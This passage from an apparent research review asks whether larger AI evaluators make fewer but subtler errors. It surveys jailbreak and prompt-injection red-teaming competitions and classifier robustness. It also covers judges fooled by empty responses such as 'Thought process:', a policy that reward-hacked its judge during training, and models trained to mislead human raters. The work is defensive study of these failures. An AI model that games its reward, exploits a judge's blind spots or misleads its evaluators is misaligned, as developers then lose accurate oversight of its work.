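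Training made a larger difference than size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, saved at successive stages of its training. The ready-made disguises always worked on the original model. They worked half the time after training on example answers, 67% of the time after preference training, and 90% of the time after a final stage of reinforcement learning. In another comparison, extra safety training for a 4-billion-parameter assistant cut the success rate of the rewriting attack from 98% to 75% but raised that of the gradient-guided search from 36% to 67%.

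Other comparisons of assistants found trends in opposite directions. *SoK* (2025), a security analysis of GPT and DeepSeek models, found that a gradient-guided attack succeeded 33% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that larger assistants tended to be more robust, but with only seven models the trend could easily be due to chance. Here too, differences between developers can hide the effect of size. An attack succeeded 62% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral but only 31% of the time against a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta.

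### Red-teaming by people

Automated searches may miss attacks that a person would think of. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers try to make assistants behave badly, a practice called red-teaming. The workers made 38,961 attempts on models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

Each size came in four versions. The first had a minimal prompt to act as an assistant, and the second had a longer prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third used rejection sampling, a form of best-of-n. It generated 16 responses and kept the two that a preference model (or reward model) rated least harmful. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using the same preference model.

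A preference model's scores showed the RLHF models becoming harder to attack as they grew, but showed no trend for the other three versions. RLHF had trained the RLHF models to score well with a preference model, however, so their scores may have improved more than their behaviour. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size, but those ratings are noisy. When other people reviewed a sample of conversations, agreement about which attacks had succeeded was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

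The rejection-sampling models provide more direct evidence about evaluators. Ganguli and colleagues always used a preference model the same size as the assistant, so the evaluator filtering the responses grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The filtered assistant didn't become harder to attack, but rejection sampling was already the strongest protection at the smallest size, mostly because it chose evasive answers, so there may have been little room to improve.

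Newer red-teaming covers far more attempts and much stronger models, but it is less informative about size because developers often don't publish parameter counts. In a competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules while using tools to carry out tasks. Over 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every type of scenario. More capable models were slightly more robust on average, with many exceptions. The paper describes GPT-4.5 as about ten times larger than GPT-4o, but GPT-4.5 was not proportionally more robust.

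A later competition also measured whether users would notice an attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants hid instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a highly capable model.

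The number of successes grew roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. In most scenarios the user wouldn't learn of a successful attack from the agent's reply, though someone who carefully read a record of the agent's actions would notice it.

Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute have broken every system they tested, but some systems now take much longer. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second. The report attributes such improvements mainly to the effort developers put into defences. It found that scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness, but that analysis used data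 from the 2025 competition, so it doesn't independently confirm the competition's result.

Resistance to jailbreaks can also vary within one system, where size is constant. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies reported that jailbreaking a single model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. Davies attributed the difference to the developer's much greater investment in defending against biological misuse, including separate classifiers that watch for harmful conversations.

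*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the smaller version was more accurate in two families of safety classifiers. ShieldGemma's overall accuracy was 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion, and LlamaGuard-3's was 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. Overall accuracy counts ordinary mistakes together with successful attacks. It also doesn't show whether the smaller versions recognised harmful prompts better or just flagged more prompts.

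All ten classifiers in one part of that study did worse on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 from public benchmarks. Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters had the highest overall accuracy but also the largest drop, 57 percentage points, while a 5-billion-parameter Granite model dropped only 6.

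## Looking for gross errors in large judges

If large evaluators make only subtle errors, a large judge should reject a response that contains no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a range of judges on ten such responses. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were stock openings: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

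The judges saw a question, a reference answer and a response, and had the easy task of deciding whether the response's final answer matched the reference. The questions came from three mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH and AIME, from easiest to hardest) and two benchmarks of general questions (Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning). None of the ten responses contained an answer, so every acceptance was an obvious error.

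### Larger judges and empty responses

Qwen2.5's 7B judge accepted these empty responses 12.6% of the time on average, and its 72B judge accepted them 66.8% of the time. The larger judge did worse on all five benchmarks. But it was better at judging ordinary answers, scoring 94.3% on the VerifyBench benchmark to the 7B judge's 89.05%. It therefore made about half as many ordinary errors and about five times as many gross ones. On a harder version of VerifyBench, though, the 7B judge scored slightly higher, 80.2% to 78.3%.

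The false-acceptance rate doesn't rise steadily with size. Among the seven Qwen2.5 judges, the 0.5B model had the lowest rate, but its verdicts on real answers agreed with human verdicts only slightly more often than chance. The rate rose sharply at 1.5B and 3B, was low at 7B and 14B, and climbed again at 32B and 72B. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend mid-sized judges.

That advice may not carry over to other families. Llama 3's 70B judge made far fewer ordinary errors than its 8B judge but about as many gross ones. VerifyBench accuracy rose from 79.95% for the 8B judge to 92.5% for the 70B, while the share of empty responses accepted went from 76.9% to 80.6%.

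Proprietary judges did better on average. OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0% of the empty responses, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 14.6%. But a policy can use whichever response works best, so the worst case matters more than the average. On GSM8K, o1 accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 37.3% of questions, and on MATH, Claude accepted a blank space for 57.7%. The developers don't publish these models' parameter counts, so the results show only that highly capable judges can make gross errors. GPT-4o and the 72B Qwen2.5 judge scored almost the same on VerifyBench, but the Qwen2.5 judge accepted empty responses more than four times as often.

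### A training run that collapsed

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem by accident while training a 7B policy, using the 72B Qwen2.5 judge to provide the reward. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence rose sharply. They then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with nothing but "Thought Process:" and nearly all the rest with similar openings. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

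This error was about as severe as possible, because the policy stopped answering questions altogether. Reading a single response would have exposed it, but a developer who looked only at the reward would have thought training was going very well.

A policy gains from giving empty responses if the judge accepts them more often than it accepts the policy's real attempts. Suppose a policy solves 40% of its problems. The 7B judge's highest false-acceptance rate on any benchmark was 31%, so the policy would earn less reward from empty responses than from trying. The 72B judge's highest rate was 91%, so empty responses would more than double the policy's reward. On harder problems, of which the policy solves only 10%, empty responses would earn more than trying under the 7B judge too, so a judge that is safe on easy problems can still be exploitable on hard ones.

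### Do large judges ignore the response?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. When the two match, the judge accepts the response regardless of its content. They had noticed Claude 4 occasionally doing this. A smaller judge can't solve as many problems, so it has to compare the response with the reference.

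To test this idea, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. The table gives average false-acceptance rates for the two Qwen2.5 judges.

| Benchmark | 7B | 7B, no question | 72B | 72B, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.8% | 0.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 22.1% | 6.1% | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME | 3.9% | 0.0% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 9.0% | 0.2% | 51.4% | 4.9% |
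| NaturalReasoning | 15.2% | 2.3% | 62.3% | 50.1% |

In mathematics, the larger judge no longer does worse when the judges aren't shown the question, as the explanation predicts. On NaturalReasoning, though, the 72B judge still accepted half of the empty responses. A judge can't solve a question it hasn't seen, so something else must cause most of those errors. Removing the question is also impractical for many general questions, because the judge needs it to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

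Zhao and colleagues had four judges reason step by step before answering, sampled five verdicts for each response and took the majority. The table compares these majority verdicts with the verdicts the same judges gave without reasoning first.

| Judge | GSM8K, immediate → reasoned | MATH, immediate → reasoned | AIME, immediate → reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
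| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |

When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, they all accepted empty responses most often on the easiest problems and least often on the hardest. The larger judge in each family also accepted more of them than the smaller one. Both patterns fit the idea that a judge accepts a response when its own solution matches the reference. The verdicts that the Llama judges gave without reasoning don't fit this idea. The 8B judge accepted 82% of empty responses on AIME, a contest for strong secondary-school students, and it is very unlikely to have solved most of those problems, especially without reasoning.

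Reasoning before answering is therefore an unreliable defence. Across all five benchmarks, it lowered the 72B Qwen2.5 judge's rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7B judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. The 7B judge's advantage over the 72B judge came partly from having the 7B judge answer without reasoning first.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) shows more generally that judges don't simply compare a response with the reference. When given references that conflicted with what they had learned in training, judges often failed to follow them. This problem could be worse in larger judges. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) found tasks on which larger language models relied more on what they had learned in training and less on the prompt. For example, when asked to repeat a sentence containing a misspelling, larger models corrected the misspelling more often. McKenzie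 and colleagues also warn that such trends can reverse at larger sizes, so the rise from 14B to 72B may not continue.

An instruction may not prevent the problem. The standard prompt for General-Verifier, a judge trained specifically to compare answers, tells it not to solve the question, but it still accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 87% of AIME questions.

### Retraining against known errors

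Zhao and colleagues also found a simple remedy. They took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to 160,000 ordinary judging examples, and fine-tuned the 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 models on the combined set.

The retrained 7B judge accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average, and the 32B judge 0.8% of the time. Their worst rates on any benchmark were 2.9% and 5.4%. None of the ten responses appeared in the added examples, so the judges had learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. They didn't become too strict either, since the 7B judge's accuracy on VerifyBench rose from 89.05% to 94.45%.

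The added examples explain less of the improvement than they seem to, because training on ordinary examples had already removed most of the problem. An earlier project, which involved three of the same researchers, trained a 7B judge on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone. That judge's average rate was only 1.1%, although its worst was 11.5%. The labels for those examples came from the 72B Qwen2.5 model, which accepts two-thirds of empty responses. Labels from a flawed judge can apparently be used to train a sounder one if the training examples don't trigger the first judge's flaws.

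This is good evidence that developers can easily fix a known gross error in judges of different sizes, but weaker evidence about errors nobody has found yet. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for more short strings, and one of the retrained judges still accepted at least one of them on about 2% to 10% of prompts, depending on the benchmark. Retraining did help in practice. With an ordinary 30B judge, 8 of 20 training runs collapsed into producing wrong answers that the judge accepted, but none did with a retrained version of the same judge.

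### Judges released in 2026

Newer judges have improved unevenly. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested two judges from 2026 on 471 mathematics problems, using 14 kinds of response that were empty or meaningless, or that simply claimed to be correct. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each kind on at most 1.5% of the problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a single opening curly bracket on 84.7% of the problems, but none of the other kinds on more than 3.2%. Its average false-acceptance rate over the 14 kinds is only about 6%, which makes it look much safer than it is.

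This comparison shows that a recent judge can resist almost every known gross error and still have one that a policy could exploit most of the time. The two judges differ in more than size, so we can't conclude from it that larger judges are worse.

The Qwen3.6 judge didn't see the questions, so it can't have accepted the bracket because it had solved the problems. Removing the question apparently doesn't always prevent gross errors, even in mathematics. In the same test, the older Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the problems. Zhao and colleagues had found a rate of 12.1% for the same judge and response on MATH, also without the question. The two groups used different problems and prompts, and the prompts probably explain much of the gap. Because a false-acceptance rate describes a judge with a particular prompt, developers should test the exact combination they plan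 to use.

A gross error does no harm until a policy produces the response that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues sampled about 175,000 responses from a 1.5B policy, and only 19 belonged to any of the 14 kinds. To study exploitation, they first had to fine-tune the policy to produce these responses occasionally. They then calculated each kind's "exposure" by multiplying how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. If a policy writes 256 responses per training step, 1% of them are lone brackets, and the judge accepts 60% of those, lone brackets receive about 1.5 rewards per step.

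Exposure predicted which kind of response the policy would exploit first. The kind with the highest exposure came first in all 12 main runs where the policy exploited an error, while the kind that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6. All of the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where the policy seldom earned a reward legitimately. A judge with a serious gross error may therefore work well with one policy and fail with another that produces the triggering response more often.

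Blocking one error at a time gave little protection. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the kind of response the policy had exploited first in an earlier run. The policy exploited another kind instead, only 10 and 20 training steps later than before, in runs of 300 steps each.

Judges that look at images did better. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, answers to questions about charts, medical images and other pictures. Adding a generic explanation that mentioned nothing specific to the question made the judges slightly more likely to reject an answer. But adding an ordinary plausible explanation lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 42.4% to 29.7% on average.

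This fits the idea that modern judges mainly make subtle errors. But the test was easier than Zhao and colleagues' in one respect, because the empty text accompanied a wrong answer instead of replacing it, so the judge always had something to check.

Plausible explanations affected larger Qwen3-VL judges less, lowering the rejection rate for wrong answers by 40 percentage points for the 2B judge, 23 for the 8B and 18 for the 32B. But with the explanation present, the 32B judge rejected 26.0% of wrong answers and the 2B judge 27.1%, because the 2B judge had started out rejecting most answers, right or wrong. The 32B judge did, however, reject far fewer correct answers.

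### Reward models and off-topic answers

Reward models don't receive a reference answer, and most of their exploitable errors involve text that looks respectable. *HARVE* introduced a benchmark called RewardHackBench in June 2026, with 1,203 pairs that each contain a good response and a flawed one. For about two-thirds of the pairs, two attorneys wrote or revised the good answers, which cover questions about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, such as an invented legal authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students checked the results. The remaining pairs come from an earlier benchmark of general questions.

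Some of these flaws take legal knowledge to spot, but others are gross. In one category, the flawed response answers a related but different question. The largest reward model, InternLM2 with 20B parameters, scored the off-topic response higher in 33% of these pairs, compared with 8% for an 8B model from the Skywork family. The two families differ in more than size, but the result shows that a 20B reward model can make errors that a reader who knew the question would notice immediately.

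### What happened in Go

Experience with Go suggests that developers may not always be able to train gross errors away, despite Zhao and colleagues' remedy. The attack that FAR.AI cites against the superhuman program KataGo uses a strategy simple enough for people to learn. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. This is partly an evaluator's error, because KataGo chooses its moves using a network that estimates who is winning.

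*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), which describes the attack, reports that human amateurs easily beat the attacking program. The program beat KataGo by exploiting a kind of position that KataGo misjudges, not by being better at Go. Letting KataGo search further ahead on each move made the attack less successful but didn't stop it.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences. One trained KataGo on hand-built positions containing the trap, another alternated between training new attackers and retraining KataGo against them, and the third replaced KataGo's network with one of a different design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attackers succeeded with variations on the same ring strategy.

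The contrast with empty responses may come from how many forms each error can take. A judge can learn to reject any response that lacks an answer, but a ring can have countless shapes and arise in countless positions. Exploitable errors in long essays or large programs probably also take many forms. The analogy with Go is limited because a Go opponent can steer the game over many moves, while an evaluator usually judges a finished text.

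### Trading one error for another

A larger evaluator may also stop making some gross errors and start making others. InternLM2 is the only family on RewardHackBench with two sizes of reward model, 1.8B and 20B. The larger model preferred the good response more often overall, 79.9% of the time against 70.0%, and did better in ten of the thirteen subcategories. It did worse in two, both of which involve fake or unsupported authority. In one of these, the smaller model preferred the flawed response in 3 of 67 pairs and the larger one in 14. In the other, the difference was small enough to be chance. Within this family, the larger model did replace some errors with others, but the evidence for this comes mainly from those 67 pairs.

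Canale cites a preprint with a more dramatic example from Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that answer questions about images. It reports that one kind of error, "language shortcuts", fell from 27.5% to 4.7% between the 7B and 72B models, while another, "visual sycophancy", rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

The second pair of figures in the preprint has since been corrected. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) tests a model by replacing each image with a black one and asking the same question. When the model takes a language shortcut, its internal probabilities show that it detects the missing image, but its answer hardly depends on the image. In visual sycophancy, the answer depends on the image, but the model still invents an answer when the image is black.

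The earlier versions tested for visual sycophancy by checking whether the model's own response was more probable than a fixed refusal sentence. A model's own response is almost always more probable, even when that response is a refusal, so the test counted thousands of refusals as invented answers. The error was most obvious for Qwen3-VL-32B, which invented answers for only 1.1% of black images but received a visual sycophancy rate of 98.9%.

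With the correction, visual sycophancy in Qwen2.5-VL rises from 25.5% at 7B to 40.1% at 72B. The fall in language shortcuts is unchanged, and proper refusals rise from 46.9% to 55.2%. Sycophancy still replaces language shortcuts in the larger model, but much less than in the uncorrected figures. The overall share of black images for which the model invented an answer fell only from 45.8% to 40.4%, so the reason for invented answers changed much more than their frequency.

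Other model families don't show the same exchange. Both errors were more common in the 90B version of Llama 3.2 Vision than in the 11B version, with language shortcuts rising from 21.2% to 34.7% and visual sycophancy from 34.3% to 48.0%. In the newer Qwen3-VL family, visual sycophancy was 3.9% at 8B and 0.9% at 32B. Hong and Quan suspect that changes in later training explain the improvement between generations, though their data can't rule out other differences.

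All these models were answering questions rather than judging another model's work. The results make it plausible that a larger judge could replace one gross error with another, but the InternLM2 comparison is more direct evidence that this happens in evaluators.

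## Testing whether the remaining errors are harder to detect

Anyone who reads a lone bracket or an off-topic answer can see that it is wrong. Whether other errors count as subtle depends on the checker, which may be a person with a few minutes, a weaker model, a model of similar ability, or a probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity). Any of these checkers can be wrong. For example, a gold model misses the errors it shares with the proxy, and people misread altered images that no longer clearly show their class.

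### How errors can become both rarer and harder to catch

When one model checks another, the dangerous cases are those that both get wrong. Suppose each model misjudges a share p of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on p² of cases. More generally, both are wrong on a share of

p² + r·p(1 − p)

where r is the error correlation. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two models are wrong on exactly the same cases. Dividing by p gives p + r(1 − p), the chance that the second model misses an error the first has made.

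The numbers below are made up to illustrate the formula.

| | Two smaller checkers | Two larger checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each | 10% | 5% |
| Error correlation | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Cases that both get wrong | 3.25% | 2.6% |
| Chance that the second misses an error by the first | 32.5% | 52.5% |

Each larger checker makes half as many errors, but the second catches fewer than half of the first's errors, down from about two-thirds. The errors that neither catches therefore fall by only a fifth. If the correlation between the checkers' errors had stayed at 0.25, the errors missed by both would have fallen to 1.4% of cases. If it had risen above about 0.63, they would have become more common, even though each checker had improved. So an evaluator's errors can become both fewer and subtler, and the net effect depends on how much the correlation rises.

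### Do more capable models share more mistakes?

Goel and colleagues designed a similarity measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) to compare pairs of models at different levels of accuracy. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. CAPA therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

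CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option when each samples an option from the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement assumes that each model keeps its average probability of being right and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2)/3, or about 65%. If their observed agreement is 80%, CAPA is about 0.42. In the simplest case, with two options, equal accuracy and a definite answer from each model, CAPA equals r.

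Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers, so that models copied or adapted from one another wouldn't distort the result. On both sets of questions, the more accurate models' mistakes were more alike. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

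Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion with a simpler measure. (They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who tested reward models in mathematics.) For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

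Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In a regression on the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each was one standard deviation more accurate than average, they did so about 74% of the time.

This measure differs from r, because two models could rarely be wrong on the same question yet always choose the same wrong answer when they are. Identical wrong answers are a particular problem for judges that work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, this method overrated models less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same developer, because wrong answers that matched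 the key were marked correct.

Both studies compare models by accuracy, which tends to rise with size but also depends on training, so they don't isolate the effect of size. Multiple-choice questions are also only a rough substitute for judging another model's work.

### Shared difficulty or shared blind spots

Models may also miss the same questions simply because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are easy and two models never miss them, while each independently misses 20% of the hard ones. Each model's overall error rate is 10%, but both are wrong on 2% of all questions, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent overall. The correlation between their errors is about 0.11, even though their errors on the hard questions are independent.

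In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. Most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. This seriously challenges the earlier results, one of which Garg had worked on.

The challenge isn't decisive, because adjusting for question difficulty can hide blind spots that models share, and it hides them most when every model has them. Jo and colleagues showed this in a second experiment. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share a lot of training, the models looked almost unrelated, because the analysis treated any question that all of them missed as a hard question. As they added other developers' models, some of those questions turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models, and the measured correlation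 rose. On the larger leaderboard, they concluded that some sharing was real, because models grouped together by developer and family more than by the subjects they were good at.

Other evidence suggests that difficulty explains only part of the overlap. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, and when all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed and estimated how accurate a majority vote would be if the judges' errors were independent at each level of difficulty. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall in accuracy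 compared with fully independent votes, or 13.5% with a finer division into ten levels. Questions that divide people aren't necessarily hard for models, though, so this may understate the role of difficulty.

The formula for joint errors uses the raw correlation, so the cause of the correlation doesn't change how many of the first model's errors get past a second model. The cause does affect the remedy, because a checker with different training could catch a shared misconception but would probably also struggle with a question that is hard for everyone.

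Weak models share errors too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 models making rough estimates of quantities and found that their average errors on each item correlated at about 0.65, after limiting the influence of extreme cases. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which tested the common sense of 12 models, may be a counterexample to the trend of more capable models sharing more errors. The five pairs of models with the most similar failures all came from a group of weaker open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. It is well established that models share many mistakes, but less certain that this overlap keeps growing as they improve.

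### When two models accept the same false claim

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, November 2026) comes closer than a multiple-choice test to showing what happens when one model is supposed to catch another's errors. The researchers had pairs of models judge whether the same claims were true, using five sets of claims and 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. When both models accept a false claim, which the researchers call false agreement, neither objects.

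The two models' error rates limit but don't determine how often both accept the same false claim. If one accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the other a share p₂, the share both accept is at most the smaller of the two and at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both could accept anywhere from 0% to 5% of false claims, and would accept 0.5% if their errors were independent.

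Calculating these limits requires labels, which developers often lack when they need oversight most. Gorbett and colleagues propose a minimum for shared errors that requires no labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if two models both accept both, they share an error. The consistency floor is the share of pairs where this happens.

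Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, but the floor, which is computed without labels, is 6% and misses the other four errors. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, for instance, their verdicts are consistent and look the same as those of two models that agree on the truth. No statistic based only on the models' verdicts can raise this floor without a further assumption about which claims are true.

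Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activity reveals errors that its answers don't. They trained linear probes, which classify a claim as true or false from a weighted sum of numbers inside the model as it processes the claim. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the threshold for the models' own yes-or-no answers so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did.

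| | Models' answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint errors expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Additional joint errors from correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Average error correlation | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The probes reduced false agreement by about a third, almost entirely because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent than those in the models' answers. The probes also had the advantage of training on labelled claims, which the models did not have, so the result doesn't show that reading a model's internal activity is always better than asking it for an answer.

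Those figures come from a simple probe that compares the internal activity a claim produces with the averages for true and false claims. Probes fitted by logistic regression were more accurate, but their remaining errors were slightly harder to expose. A second probe of the same kind exposed 39% of the better probe's errors with logistic regression, compared with 43% with the simple method. A classifier trained to pick out false agreements also did worse on the logistic probes, partly because these more accurate probes left fewer and harder cases to find.

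Checking for contradictions gave the opposite result. On three of the four datasets where the researchers could build opposite claims, the consistency floor caught a larger share of the logistic probes' shared errors than of the simple probes'. On one set of yes-or-no reading questions, it caught 37% of them, against 5% for the simple probes. Even within one experiment, then, the more accurate probes' errors were harder to detect with two tests and easier to detect with a third.

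Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With simple probes, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing which companies made the models.

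All of this concerns fixed claims. When one model judges text that another has written, the two models' errors may overlap more, because the writer has already chosen the answer it rated highest.

### Whether stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch

An older line of research gives a checker work from models of different strengths and measures how many flaws the checker finds. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to summarise part of a text and to write critiques of summaries. Larger models' summaries were harder to critique, but larger models also wrote more helpful critiques and, on most tasks, were better at criticising their own work.

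People found about 50% more flaws with those critiques than without them. However, Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to recognise them. A larger model might still detect that an answer is bad without being able to identify the problem. "Harder to critique" is also ambiguous, since a summary can be harder to critique because it has fewer flaws, even if each one is as obvious as before.

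*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) found that Google's PaLM 2 models were limited in their ability to criticize their own answers. Larger models were generally good at judging the answers of smaller ones, whose mistakes tended to be more obvious. Larger models were also better at judging their own answers in school mathematics, where rechecking the working can expose a mistake. On two other tasks, models of every size judged their own answers poorly. One of those tasks tests for common misconceptions, and a model that gives a wrong answer because it has learned a misconception will usually approve that answer.

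Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the number of errors from how easy they are to catch. They used 15 models as both solvers and verifiers, on 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 questions in other subjects. The verifiers saw no reference answers. To compare solvers fairly, Zhou and colleagues measured how often a verifier rejected wrong solutions only on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once.

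Almost every verifier had more trouble detecting the stronger solvers' mistakes. In the result from this experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 verifier rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 17% of those from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

The stronger solver could still leave fewer undetected errors overall. If the Llama model were wrong on half of its attempts and the Qwen3 model on a tenth, the verifier would accept wrong solutions on 16% of the Llama model's attempts and 8.3% of the Qwen3 model's. Wrong solutions would fall by four-fifths, and undetected ones by about half.

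Zhou and colleagues found a likely explanation in the solutions. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves or made other mistakes visible on the surface. Strong solvers were more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, which produced a tidy solution with a wrong answer. The researchers also used another model to look for surface errors across many solutions, and these errors became less common as solvers improved.

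Using a better verifier didn't always help. On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers' accuracy in judging solutions rose almost linearly with their ability to solve the problems themselves. On hard mathematics problems, their accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the solver was strong, GPT-4o helped little more than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 verifier, and neither helped much. A larger verifier is therefore least useful on hard problems and with strong solvers, where help would be most valuable.

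This is good evidence that more capable policies make errors that are harder for models to catch. It doesn't show that larger evaluators' own errors are subtler, because the errors that varied were the solver's. The stronger solvers also differed in training, and some of that training may have rewarded solutions that passed a checker.

### How training against a checker hides errors

Rewarding work that passes a check tends to leave the errors that the check misses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning with imperfect rewards to train 7-billion-parameter models that answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. For the questions, one reward model imitated people's evaluations of arguments and another was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs,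 the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

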